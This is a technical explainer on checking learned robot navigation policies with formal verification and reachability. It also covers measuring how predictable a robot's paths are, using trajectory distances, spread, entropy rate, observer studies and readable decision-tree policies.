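A policy can satisfy every collision rule by keeping so far from obstacles that it never reaches some goals. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how bold each policy is, meaning how close an obstacle straight ahead can be while the policy still drives forward. For a distance d, the solver looks for an observation on which the policy drives forward although an obstacle straight ahead is closer than d. If it finds one, the next check uses a smaller d, and otherwise a larger one. The search covered distances from 18 cm to 1 m, and each check halves the remaining range, so seven checks are enough to find the limit to within 1 cm.

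One of the two surviving policies may drive forward when an obstacle is slightly more than 42 cm away. The other never drives forward when an obstacle is closer than 88 cm. If a goal is 50 cm ahead with a post 20 cm behind it, the second policy can't drive straight to the goal, because the post is only 70 cm away.

Designers could tell the people who work near the robot about such a limit. The limit covers every goal direction and every permitted reading on the other beams, whereas test runs only show how close the robot has come so far. However, it applies only to obstacles straight ahead, so the robot may pass much closer to something at its side.

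### Rules that a policy learns and then breaks

An earlier version of a policy sometimes satisfied a full-circle rule that a later version from the same random seed broke. Amir and colleagues saved five versions per seed and counted 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO, although every version had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs. The low number for PPO fits its design, which keeps each update small. The true number for DDQN may be higher because many of its checks timed out.

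Corsi found it more useful to finish training and then check all the saved versions that perform well than to stop as soon as one version passes every check. Pausing to run the solver would slow training considerably. To choose among the versions that pass, he recommends testing how they behave in runs.

### Why a quicker search is not enough

Gradient search is a much faster way to look for violations. It starts from one observation, calculates which small change to the inputs would most increase the score of the forbidden action, makes that change and repeats. Amir and colleagues ran it for 40 steps on each policy and collision rule, starting from the middle of each input's range and using the same margin as the solver.

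| Algorithm | Violations found by gradient search | Violations found by the solver | Share found by gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

A designer who relied on the gradient search would have missed 705 broken rules. The search would also have made DDQN look safer than Reinforce, although the solver found almost the same number of violations for both. It started from only one point per check and would probably have found more violations with several. But even with many starting points, it could not prove that a rule holds.

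### What a violation means

A violation proves that the permitted set contains at least one bad observation. It doesn't show how much of the set is bad, which the violation rate does, or whether the robot will ever encounter that observation. Corsi notes that the policies selected for this study never collided in test runs, yet the solver found rare situations in which some of them fail.

The permitted set for the first collision rule contains both common and very unusual observations. It includes readings of about 1.00, 0.36, 0.21, 0.18, 0.21, 0.36 and 1.00 m, which a robot gets when it faces a flat wall 18 cm away. It also includes 0.20, 1.00, 0.20, 0.15, 1.00, 0.20 and 1.00 m, which would require several thin posts around the robot. Driving forward on the first observation would be a serious fault, while the second may never occur in a real building. The solver can return either observation.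 Amir and colleagues chose such a wide set because, they argue, a robot without a map can encounter any combination of readings.

Whether a violation matters also depends on where the policy steers the robot. If the robot always turns away from walls when they are half a metre away, it won't get within 18 cm of one by itself. A violation at that distance then matters only if someone puts the robot down there or steps in front of it.

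Loops are less certain to occur on a real robot than in the solver. A real robot never turns by exactly 30 degrees and its readings vary slightly, so it stays in a loop only if its policy keeps choosing the same turns despite these differences. Reinforce and PPO policies also choose actions at random with learned probabilities during training, but the researchers treated them as deterministic for the checks. A policy that still chose at random, with a 90% probability of turning at each step, would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of turning 100 times in a row.

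Amir and colleagues ran policies on a real Turtlebot and confirmed that those with violations behaved badly. They show examples in a short video but don't give the number of trials, so the results show that such failures can happen in a real room, but not how often.

### What limits these checks in 2026

Network size is still a major obstacle, and the Turtlebot study used small networks partly because they are quicker to check. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that many tools handle only fairly shallow networks with simple units, like the Turtlebot's. The most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers, a type of network common in language models, or diffusion models, which build up an action by gradually removing noise. Most tools can't analyse these networks yet, although there have been some early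 attempts.

The proof for loops may not hold for a policy that remembers its earlier turns, because the policy may act differently when the same nine inputs return. The solver would also have to show that the contents of the memory repeat. Letting the memory take any value would avoid this problem, but the solver might then report violations that depend on memory contents the robot could never have.

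Moving obstacles cause a similar problem, because the shifted readings are correct only if nothing moves during the turn. A robot that would alternate forever in an empty corridor may escape when someone walks past. The collision rules also assume that obstacles stay still, so a robot whose policy satisfies them may still collide with a person walking towards it.

Checks of several moves also need a model of how the robot moves, and solvers like Marabou need that model to consist of linear pieces. Turning on the spot fits this requirement, but driving forward doesn't. If the goal is at distance d and angle a, its distance after a 5 cm step is

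new distance = √(d² + 0.05² − 2 × 0.05 × d × cos a)

Corsi suggests replacing such a formula with linear limits that allow every real movement and some impossible ones. Here, the new distance lies between d − 0.05 and d + 0.05. If a rule holds under these looser limits, it holds for the real robot. But a violation may be a false alarm, such as a robot that drives straight at its goal and ends up 5 cm farther from it, so the designer has to check each violation against the exact formula.

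Closed-loop reachability follows the robot and its policy together over many steps. It starts with a set of possible positions, calculates every action the policy could take from them, and works out every position the robot could reach. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the robot can't collide within the steps checked.

Suppose a robot is between 1.0 and 1.2 m from a wall and always covers half the remaining distance in its next step. It never reaches the wall. A simple calculation with ranges, however, ignores that the length of the step depends on the distance, so it also combines the shortest distance with the longest step:

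| Step | Actual distance to the wall | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 to 1.20 m | 1.00 to 1.20 m |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.60 m | 0.40 to 0.70 m |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.30 m | 0.05 to 0.50 m |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.15 m | −0.20 to 0.475 m |

After three steps, the calculation can no longer rule out a collision. Better methods track how the quantities depend on each other, but some excess usually remains and can grow with every step. For a mapless policy, the calculation must also predict the lidar readings at every possible position, which requires a map. The robot can drive without a map, but a proof about its whole route covers only the rooms on the map used for the proof.

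A fixed safety distance may not be enough for a faster robot. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that safety also depends on the robot's speed and heading, the limits of its motors, the range of its sensors and the motion of obstacles. For example, a robot driving at 3 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop, so braking alone can't keep it from hitting a wall 2 m ahead.

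Derajić uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates for each state of the robot whether any sequence of commands could still avoid a collision. Closed-loop reachability instead calculates what happens under one particular policy. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is too slow to recalculate whenever the robot sees new surroundings, so he trained networks to approximate its results. Some of these networks calculate only a correction for the robot's motion, and the controller subtracts this correction from the measured distance to the obstacle. Because the correction is never negative, a network error can't make the inside of a detected obstacle count as safe, though it may still leave the robot too little room to brake. The usual way to calculate the training data works only for robots whose state consists of a few numbers. A new search method raised the limit to 13 numbers, but its results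 are approximate.

Other methods handle larger systems but give weaker guarantees. One trains a second network as a barrier function, which gives every state a number that is negative where the robot is safe. If the policy can never push this number above zero, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. But Manganaris and colleagues warn that a barrier function learned from samples may fail at states between those samples, so a solver still has to check it. Run-time monitoring checks the robot while it drives and can stop it when something goes wrong. Falsification searches for a run that breaks a rule and needs fewer assumptions about the network, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the policy always follows the rule. Manganaris and colleagues expect research to move further towards weaker guarantees, which hold only with a certain probability and for a short time.

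## Measuring predictability from trajectories

People who share a corridor with a robot have to cope with its whole route. Designers can measure routes by recording the robot's position, heading and speed in every run, then comparing the recordings with an expected path, with each other, or with an observer's forecasts. Two robots that look the same in one of these comparisons can differ in another.

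Suppose a robot has to cross 4 m of open floor in 20 steps, and its designers expect it to drive straight. Policy A always veers steadily left until it is 0.3 m off the line at the halfway mark, then heads straight for the goal. Policy B drives the same kind of path but veers left or right with equal probability, chosen at random at the start.

### Distance from an expected path

The simplest measure is lateral deviation, the robot's sideways distance from the expected path. In every run, both policies have a maximum deviation of 0.30 m and a mean of 0.15 m. The designers have to calculate it separately for each run, because B's average path is exactly straight and would show no deviation.

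Lateral deviation doesn't measure backtracking. It stays at zero if a robot drives 2 m along the line, reverses for 1 m and then carries on to the goal. The Fréchet distance increases with this kind of reversal. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) describes it as the length of a leash. A person walks the robot's path and a dog walks the line. Each can go at any speed or stop, but has to follow its path in order. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both of them finish. While the person reverses from the 2 m mark to the 1 m mark, the dog does best to wait at 1.5 m, so the Fréchet distance is 0.5 m.

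A program works with recorded points instead of continuous paths. It pairs the points of one path with those of the other, in order from start to finish, so that every point has at least one partner. If M is such a pairing and |p − q| is the distance between two paired points, then

Fréchet distance = min over all M of the largest |p − q| in M

dynamic time warping = min over all M of the sum of |p − q| over M

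Dynamic time warping (DTW) adds up the distances, while the Fréchet distance keeps only the largest. With a point every 20 cm along the line, policies A and B both have a Fréchet distance of 0.3 m and a DTW distance of 3.0 m from the straight path. Recording twice as many points would double the DTW distance to 6.0 m without any change in the robot's behaviour. *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) therefore uses a normalised version that doesn't grow with the length of the recording. Dividing the DTW distance by the number of points gives about 0.14 m for both policies.

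Another normalised score, common for robots that follow written route instructions, runs from 0 to 1. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives it as

nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × d))

where |R| is the length of the reference path, here counted in points, and d is the radius within which the robot counts as having reached its goal. A perfect match scores 1. Policies A and B score 0.49 with a radius of 0.2 m and 0.67 with a radius of 0.36 m, and navigation papers have used both radii. A stricter version gives a run zero if the robot doesn't reach the goal.

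The Fréchet distance is better than DTW for finding a brief, large departure. If a robot follows the line exactly except at one of the 21 points, where it swerves 1 m sideways, its Fréchet distance is 1 m, but its DTW distance per point is only about 5 cm. A robot that drives 14 cm to one side of the line all the way has a larger DTW distance per point, though most people would find its path less alarming.

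Neither measure accounts for timing. If a robot stops for ten seconds mid-route, all the points recorded during the stop can pair with the same point on the expected path and add nothing to the distance. As *The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) points out, two different trajectories can have a DTW distance of zero. Designers who care about unexpected stops have to list them separately or compare the robot's actual and expected positions at the same moments.

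The choice of measure can also change how convincing a result looks. *VAMOS* (2025) tested whether a navigation model predicts paths better after training on pooled data than on data from a single robot. On one dataset, the average error and the Fréchet distance between thinned-out paths improved with moderate statistical significance. For the same predictions, the Fréchet and DTW distances between the full paths gave much stronger evidence of improvement.

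All of these measures depend on the choice of expected path. The shortest path on a map is a poor choice for a mapless robot, which can't detect dead ends in advance. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) instead compared the robot's path with a human expert's. It trained a reward on people's answers to questions about camera images, such as whether the robot could turn left. On a real Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot, this reduced the Fréchet distance to the expert's path by 26.6% compared with other camera-based methods.

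An expert's path may be one of several good ones. If the expert passes a box on the left, a robot that passes it equally well on the right gets a large distance. Designers can record several experts and use the distance to the nearest path. They can also check how much the experts differ from each other. One method in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, compares a robot's distance from the expert runs with the average and standard deviation of the Fréchet distances between those runs. If experts' paths are typically 20 cm apart, a robot that strays 25 cm from one of them is not very unusual. The method compares the part of the run completed so far with the same stretch of the expert paths, so it can be used before the robot has finished.

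### Path length and smoothness

Extra path length is easy to measure but not very sensitive. A path that bulges by 0.3 m on a 4 m course is only 1.1% longer than the straight line. Success weighted by path length would give both policies 0.99, although someone standing 0.3 m to the left of the line would be in the way of policy A every time.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high values mean that the robot starts, brakes or swerves abruptly. With four positions x₁ to x₄ along one axis, recorded Δt seconds apart, it is roughly

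jerk = (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / Δt³

Dividing by the cube of the time between readings magnifies measurement errors. At ten readings a second, an error of 1 cm in x₂ changes the calculated jerk by 3 × 0.01 / 0.1³ = 30 m/s³. For comparison, a robot that takes half a second to reach a deceleration of 1 m/s² has a jerk of 2 m/s³. Designers should therefore smooth the positions first or calculate jerk from the wheel speeds.

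Because the Turtlebot moves in separate steps, a better measure of its oscillation is how often it switches between left and right turns. The rate should be per minute or per step, not per metre, because a robot that alternates between turns on the spot travels no distance.

Both measures give the same values for policies A and B, whose paths are identical or mirror images of each other. A smooth path can be comfortable for a bystander and still be hard to predict.

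### Spread across repeated runs

To tell A from B, the designers have to compare runs with each other. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, studied how much a policy's results vary when its surroundings, sensors or motors are uncertain. In their example, one robot cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, while a second cooks a decent breakfast every day. Both earn the same total reward per run on average (the same expected return), but most people would choose the second.

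Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = median of |Rᵢ − median(R)|

Here Rᵢ is the return in run i and R is the list of all returns. Half of the runs are closer to the median than the MAD and half are further away. To choose between policies, Flageat and colleagues combine the MAD with the average return:

score = average return − α × MAD

The user sets α according to how much variation matters. With α = 0, the score is the ordinary average.

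The researchers tested two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. All tests had random starting states, and most added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or network weights. Each policy ran 256 times, and each algorithm trained ten policies per setting. SAC, like TD3, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Evolution strategies (ES) instead try many slightly altered networks and move towards those with higher returns. The fourth method, R-ES, is a version of ES that also rewards a small spread. The results for Ant with only the random starting states were:

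| Algorithm | Average return | MAD | Score with α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 |

Each figure is an average over the middle half of the ten policies, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.

SAC has the higher average return, and its MAD is only 0.02% of that return, so R-ES scores better only when α, the weight on spread, exceeds about 1,300. Few users would give up more than a quarter of the return to avoid such a small spread. The trade-off is more realistic with noisy actions, where SAC had a return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119, while ES had a return of 4,349 and a MAD of 0.87.

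Evolution strategies (ES) lost much of their advantage on HalfCheetah, where TD3 had a smaller spread in four of the five settings. The finding that ES gives more reproducible policies may therefore not hold for other robots.

Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few unusual runs hardly affect it, but this is a drawback when the unusual runs are the dangerous ones. If all of the first robot's good breakfasts have the same return, more than half of its runs equal the median, so its MAD is zero, the same as for a robot that never burns an egg. The range of the middle half of the runs, which the researchers offer as an alternative, is also zero. The standard deviation would be above zero because it takes every run into account, including those with burnt eggs.

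Returns can't distinguish A from B, because both policies earn the same reward on every run. Flageat and colleagues therefore extend their measure to behaviour. They summarise each run in a few numbers, such as the average time each foot spends on the ground, calculate the distances between all pairs of runs, and take the MAD of those distances. On Ant, R-ES had a small behavioural spread even though its training measured spread only in returns. ES did less well on behavioural spread in other tasks.

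If the summary contains only the robot's final position, one of the summaries Flageat and colleagues mention, A and B look identical. If the designers compare whole paths instead, two runs of B are 0 m apart when they go the same way and about 0.6 m apart when they don't. Unless these two distances are exactly equally common, more than half of the pairs of runs have the same distance, and the MAD is zero again. The MAD measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are. The average distance between pairs works better because it is 0 m for policy A and about 0.3 m for policy B.

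### Entropy rate

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is −Σ p log₂ p. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits of entropy, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The entropy rate of a robot's trajectory is the average entropy per step, given everything the robot has done so far.

The formula is simpler for a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one:

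entropy rate = Σₓ μ(x) × [−Σᵧ P(x, y) log₂ P(x, y)]

P(x, y) is the probability of moving from state x to state y, and μ(x) is the share of time the process spends in x over the long run. The part in square brackets is the uncertainty about the next step from x.

Suppose the robot returns to the start whenever it reaches the goal. Policy A never makes a random choice, so its entropy rate is 0. Policy B makes one fair two-way choice at the start and none afterwards. One step in 20 is at the start, so policy B's entropy rate is 1/20 × 1 = 0.05 bits per step. Averaging makes the one uncertain step look unimportant, so the designers should also report the entropy for the whole run, 1 bit, and the step at which it arises.

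The entropy rate does not depend on how far apart the possible outcomes are. A robot that wobbles 1 cm to the left or right at random on every step has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step, 20 times that of B, though a bystander would see a nearly straight path. Designers can divide the floor into cells and ignore movements within a cell, which would reduce the wobbling robot's entropy to zero. But if the cells were 1 m wide and centred on the line, B's left and right paths would fall into the same cells, and its entropy would also be zero. The cell size therefore has to match the error that people can tolerate.

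A deterministic policy in a fixed scene with exact sensor readings always has an entropy rate of zero, the best possible value. This is true even if its path is strange, like that of the Turtlebot that alternates endlessly between left and right.

### Training for a low entropy rate

Designers can use entropy during training as well as afterwards. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023), the training program maximises

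expected reward − k × entropy rate

where k sets how much predictability matters. The method, Predictability-Aware RL, trains a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The logarithm of this network's squared prediction error serves as an estimate of the entropy at each step. If the network can't predict what will happen, the policy pays a penalty.

Two grid worlds show how this changes navigation. In one, part of the floor is slippery, and each step on it has a 35% chance of spinning the robot to a random direction. Policies trained with PPO often crossed the slippery part, while the predictability-aware ones took the path around it. In the other, moving obstacles stand between the robot and the goal, and the robot can switch them off for a small penalty. The predictability-aware policies consistently did so.

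Reward fell more on simulated walking robots. The table compares deterministic policies trained with PPO to policies trained with predictability-aware PPO at k = 0.5.

| Robot | Reward with PPO | Reward with k = 0.5 | Change | Entropy with PPO | Entropy with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 | 1,212 | −61% | 0.74 | −1.98 |
| Ant | 3,014 | 1,218 | −60% | 0.52 | −6.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 | 4,463 | −14% | 0.82 | −0.97 |

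The entropies depend on the units, and they can be negative because the states are continuous. Differences between them are easier to interpret. For Ant, the fall from 0.52 to −6.44 means the typical prediction error became about 30 times smaller. But the reward per step also fell, from 3.7 to 1.2, although the robot kept going for longer, so it may have become predictable partly by doing less.

With a small penalty (k = 0.05), Walker and Ant earned slightly more reward than with plain PPO and had lower entropy. Rewards varied so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the rewards as near-optimal depending on k, which is fair for small values but not for k = 0.5 on these two robots.

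On a simulated motorway, the method made cars slow down and stop overtaking. At k = 1, the average speed was 10% lower than with PPO. The total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because the drives lasted longer, but the reward per step fell by about 9%. A slower car that keeps its lane is probably easier for other drivers to deal with.

The prediction network used in the estimate receives the action as an input, so it only has to predict what the action will lead to, not which action the robot will choose. If policy B tosses its coin in a simulator without noise, the network can predict every step perfectly, and the penalty doesn't discourage the coin toss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy always achieves the lowest possible entropy rate, and that their estimate matches the true rate for deterministic policies if the prediction network is accurate. The second result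 doesn't cover a policy that still acts at random.

Second, the results show how well one particular network can learn the robot's motion. DDPG, an algorithm that produces deterministic policies, had an estimated entropy of 4.14 on Ant, higher than any other method in the comparison. Since the simulated physics has no randomness, the motion must have been hard for the network to learn. This kind of measure is arguably more useful than true entropy, because a bystander also has to learn the robot's habits from examples. However, the motions a bystander finds difficult may differ from those that are hard for the network.

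Jarne Ornia and colleagues leave open how the method would work for a robot that observes only part of its surroundings, as every mapless robot does.

### Planning for an observer's forecasts

Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, had a robot choose the route with the lowest expected number of wrong predictions by an observer who predicts each move. Their method assumes that the observer knows the goal and the floor plan and expects the robot to take a shortest route. Choosing a route this way takes about as much computation as ordinary planning.

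In an open room on a grid, many zigzag routes from one corner to the opposite corner are equally short, so the observer often has to guess between two moves. The planner takes a corridor instead if it can, even a slightly longer one, because the next move there is obvious. If it has to cross a room, it heads for a wall near the exit and follows it.

Twenty people then watched robots in seven mazes and pressed an arrow key to predict each move. The researchers excluded one person, who responded unusually slowly. Everyone saw three kinds of robot. The first chose at random among the shortest routes, the second took a shortest route but always favored certain directions, and the third used the new planner. Six of the mazes were fairly simple, and the seventh had many small rooms.

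| Robot | Steps, all mazes | Wrong forecasts, six simpler mazes | Wrong forecasts, maze with many rooms | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 189 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 499 ms |
| Fixed preference | 189 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 400 ms |
| Predictable planner | 192 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 335 ms |

These are averages per person, and the third column adds up the results from six mazes. In the maze with many rooms, the planner's route was two steps longer than the fixed preference's, but people made over three quarters fewer errors. In the simpler mazes, a fixed preference worked about as well and added no steps. People quickly learned which direction the robot favoured, which the planner's model of the observer doesn't account for. The model predicted about 14 errors in those six mazes for the robot with a fixed preference, twice as many as people made.

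A designer who can't retrain a robot for predictability could therefore start with a consistent rule for breaking ties, such as always keeping left. This removes B's random choice without lengthening the path.

The planner's robot sometimes surprised people early in a run, when it left the direct route and turned towards a corridor. After a surprise, they took longer over their next few forecasts and often got the next one wrong too. They also made more mistakes where the robot changed direction. Still, 11 of the 19 people who ranked the robots said this one was the easiest to anticipate.

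On the open course, an observer who always expects the shortest route would predict A and B equally badly. Each policy moves away from the straight line to the goal for ten steps, while the observer keeps expecting it to turn towards the goal. After the halfway mark, both drive straight to the goal and the forecasts are right. Someone who has watched policy A for a week makes no errors, while someone who knows policy B just as well still guesses the first step wrong half the time. Tests with people should therefore include both newcomers and people who know the robot.

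Participants in the maze study saw the whole floor plan from above. When an observer sees only part of the scene, the 2025 method by Lepers and colleagues can choose a route partly because the observer will be able to see the robot on it.

### Moving the start by one centimetre

Suppose policy B used a rule instead of a coin flip, sending the robot left if it starts to the left of the line and right otherwise. The robot would repeat the same path from any fixed starting point, so the policy's spread and entropy rate would both be zero. But nobody can place the robot exactly at the intended starting point, so in practice its choice of side would still look random.

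The designers can measure this by running the robot from two starting points 1 cm apart, one just to the left of the line and one just to the right. The paths are 60 cm apart at the halfway mark. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the rate of separation over t steps as

λ = (1/t) × ln(distance after t steps / distance at the start)

This is a Lyapunov exponent. For the first ten steps it is ln(60) / 10 = 0.41, so the gap grows by about half at every step. A negative value means the gap shrinks.

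Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such exponents to test trained policies on seven simulated control tasks. They shifted the starting state by 0.0001 units and followed the effect over 1,000 steps, for 20 starting states per policy. On the four tasks with walking or running robots, the policies from all three algorithms tested were chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grew exponentially but stayed within limits. In one case, changing the tilt of a walking robot's body by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps. The robots' movements didn't diverge when they took no actions, so the trained policies caused the instability.

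Policies with a high average reward could still be chaotic. Some earned a steady reward while their movements were impossible to forecast far ahead, and others did well on average but badly after certain small shifts. Young and Pugeault also reduced the chaos in one algorithm's policies by adding a penalty for divergence to its training.

Their results on simpler tasks are closer to navigation. When the task was to move a point to a fixed place, SAC and TD3 produced stable policies, and small differences at the start died out, as expected when the reward draws every run to the same spot. The same happens on the open course, where the left and right paths meet again at the goal. Over the whole run, the gap shrinks from 1 cm to almost nothing and the exponent is negative, even though the paths were 60 cm apart at the halfway mark. For a robot with a goal, designers should report the largest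 gap during the run as well as the exponent over the full run.

The result also depends on where the start is and how they move it. When the robot starts 5 cm to the left of the line, moving the start 1 cm to either side doesn't change the route. Moving it forwards never changes the route. The designers should therefore test a row of starting points across the mark, note where the route changes, and repeat the test with small changes in heading.

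### Choosing and reporting the measures

Rare events are a problem for almost every measure so far. Suppose policy C drives perfectly straight in 99 runs out of 100, but once swings 3 m to the side before it reaches the goal. Over 100 runs, the three policies compare as follows:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation in a run, averaged over runs | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.03 m |
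| Average distance between pairs of runs | 0 m | 0.30 m | 0.06 m |
| Entropy per step | 0 bits | 0.05 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Largest deviation in any run | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 3.00 m |

Policy C does better than B on all three averages and better than A on the first, but only the last row shows the run that could hurt someone. The 95th percentile, a common summary of bad cases, would not show it either, since it would be 0 m for C.

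Which measure to use depends on what the designers want to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the robot take the expected route? | Fréchet distance from the nearest acceptable path, run by run |
| Does it take the same route every time? | Average distance between pairs of runs, with the share of runs on each side |
| Can people tell what it will do next? | Wrong forecasts by real observers, with the places where they occur |
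| Does careful placement matter? | Largest gap between runs from slightly different starting points |
| How far can it stray? | Largest deviation in any run, with a recording of that run |

The results mean little without a description of the scenes, the expected path, the variation in starting position and the number of runs. A report on policy B might read: "We ran the robot 100 times on an open 4 m course, varying its starting position by up to 2 cm. It went left in 52 runs and right in 48, and never strayed more than 0.30 m from the expected path." The 95% confidence interval for the true share of left turns is then about 42% to 62%. With an even split over only 20 runs, it would be about 30% to 70%.

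The worst case needs an interval too, because the worst run so far may not be the worst possible. There is a 37% chance that 100 runs of policy C contain no swing. If no departure occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n. The designers would therefore need about 300 runs without a departure to claim a rate below 1%, and the claim would apply only to the scenes they tested.

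These intervals also apply only to one trained network, because training with another random seed may produce a policy whose paths curve to the other side.

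## Whether readable, explained or constrained policies are more predictable

A common explanation for surprising robot behaviour is that nobody can read a neural network. *XAI-N* (Roth, Liang and Manocha, 2021), for example, argues that learned navigation policies are opaque and that it is hard to predict a policy's errors without running it. If opacity is the cause, a policy should be easier to predict, and should depart less often from its designers' expectations, when people can read it, when it comes with an explanation, or when researchers can interpret its internal signals. Constraints are a useful comparison because they can change what a robot does without making its network less opaque.

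### Copying a network into a decision tree

Roth and colleagues trained a network with PPO, copied it into a decision tree and then edited the tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and the answers lead to a leaf, which gives an action. The policy for their robot, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal, took 213 inputs. Of these, 210 indicated which of 70 patches of floor around the robot the lidar found occupied, at the current time step and the two before it. The other three were the goal's distance and direction and the robot's last action.

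A program copies the network into a decision tree by running the network, recording its action for each observation and fitting trees to these examples. It keeps the tree that earns the highest reward. Each leaf covers its own region of the input space, so a designer can change the action there without affecting other regions. Changing one weight in a network can alter its response to many unrelated observations.

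The first repair dealt with oscillation, in which the robot keeps turning away from an obstacle and back towards it. A program ran the tree for 20 episodes, recorded when the robot oscillated and found 11 nodes that might be causing it. It then replaced those nodes' actions with slower versions. The results below come from one layout of obstacles that none of the policies had been trained on.

| Version | Runs with oscillation | Runs with a crash | Path length in successful runs |
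|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 0% | 9.94 m |
| Copied tree | 95% | 67% | 8.18 m |
| Edited tree | 6% | 4% | 8.29 m |

The network oscillated in every run, although its training reward penalised oscillation. The edited tree almost never oscillated, so its behaviour was much closer to what its designers wanted, but it crashed in 4% of runs. Roth and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict its path.

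The copied tree crashed in two thirds of its runs, which Roth and colleagues attributed to imperfect imitation. A designer who left the network on the robot and read the tree to learn how the network worked would be studying a different and much more dangerous policy.

Another tree froze in 28% of runs, and here the program could find the fault without running the robot. It checked all 311 leaves, found 30 that stop the robot in front of stationary obstacles, and replaced "stop" with a turn away from the side with more obstacles. After that, the robot no longer froze. Like formal verification, this search covers every possible observation, but it needs no solver. However, the repair only prevents the robot from standing still. In a dead end, a left turn could bring more obstacles into view on the left, and the next leaf might then turn the robot back to the right.

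A third repair stopped a simulated warehouse robot from blocking a person it was following. Average blocking fell from 0.7% to zero, but the repair changed 381 of the tree's 1,559 nodes and lengthened the average path by 83%, from 9.45 to 17.3.

### When a tree is too large to read

Programs made all three repairs. A person had to describe the fault, but nobody had to read the whole tree. How large a tree can be and still be readable depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

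Eight yes-or-no questions can separate at most 256 cases, so a tree with 311 leaves has some leaves at least nine questions deep. A person could answer nine questions to follow one decision in a few minutes, but checking the whole tree at one minute per leaf would take over five hours. The warehouse tree, which has 780 leaves, would take 13 hours. To forecast a run of 100 steps, a person might have to answer about 900 questions and also work out what the lidar would measure after every movement. A simulator can do that work, but it can do it equally well for a network.

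Designers could test readability by giving a colleague the tree and 50 observations, then counting how often the colleague names the right action within a minute. They could also ask the colleague what a proposed edit will change. If the answers are mostly wrong, the tree is too large to be readable, even though every question in it is simple.

A tree of this size is small for a computer. When the inputs are distances, each leaf covers a box of observations, and so does the condition of a behavioural rule. A program can calculate the exact violation rate by adding up the overlaps between the rule's box and the leaves that choose a forbidden action. Suppose a rule forbids right turns when the distance to an obstacle is between 0 and 0.2 m on the right and between 0 and 1 m on the left. If the tree turns right within this box only when the left distance is above 0.6 m, it breaks the rule on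 exactly 40% of the box. The calculation needs neither sampling nor the repeated splitting that ProVe uses.

### A navigator written partly as a program

Gu and colleagues avoided the copying step by writing the navigator themselves and leaving only eight numbers for an automatic search to tune. At each step, the program draws random points within the lidar's range, scores them and picks the best one as an intermediate goal. A simple controller then turns the robot towards that point and drives to it. The score is a weighted sum of six criteria:

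| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The straight path to the point is clear | 999.8 |
| The straight path from the point to the final goal looks clear | 205.84 |
| The path avoids the robot's last eight positions | 134.9 |
| The point is near one end of the obstacle that blocks the goal | 88.7 |
| The point needs little change of direction | 1.56 |
| The point is close to the final goal | 1.51 |

The robot keeps its intermediate goal until it is within 0.51 m of it, or until a new point scores over 200 more.

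A reader can predict some of the robot's behaviour from these numbers alone, but couldn't make such predictions by looking at the weights of a network. A point 10 metres closer to the final goal gains only about 15 points, and a better direction gains at most 5. Within a lidar range of 15 m, the two together can't reach 200, so the robot won't abandon an intermediate goal just because another point is closer or more directly ahead. It will abandon the goal if somebody blocks the straight path to it and another point is still open, because the old goal then loses 999.8 points.

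The fourth criterion also helps predict which side of an obstacle the robot will pass. It favours the end of the obstacle at the smaller angle from the direction of the goal, a pattern that staff could learn. But if both ends lie at nearly the same angle, small differences in the lidar readings and the random choice of points can decide the side, so even someone who knew the whole program couldn't predict it. Using a fixed grid of points would remove the random choice, but the side would still be sensitive to the readings.

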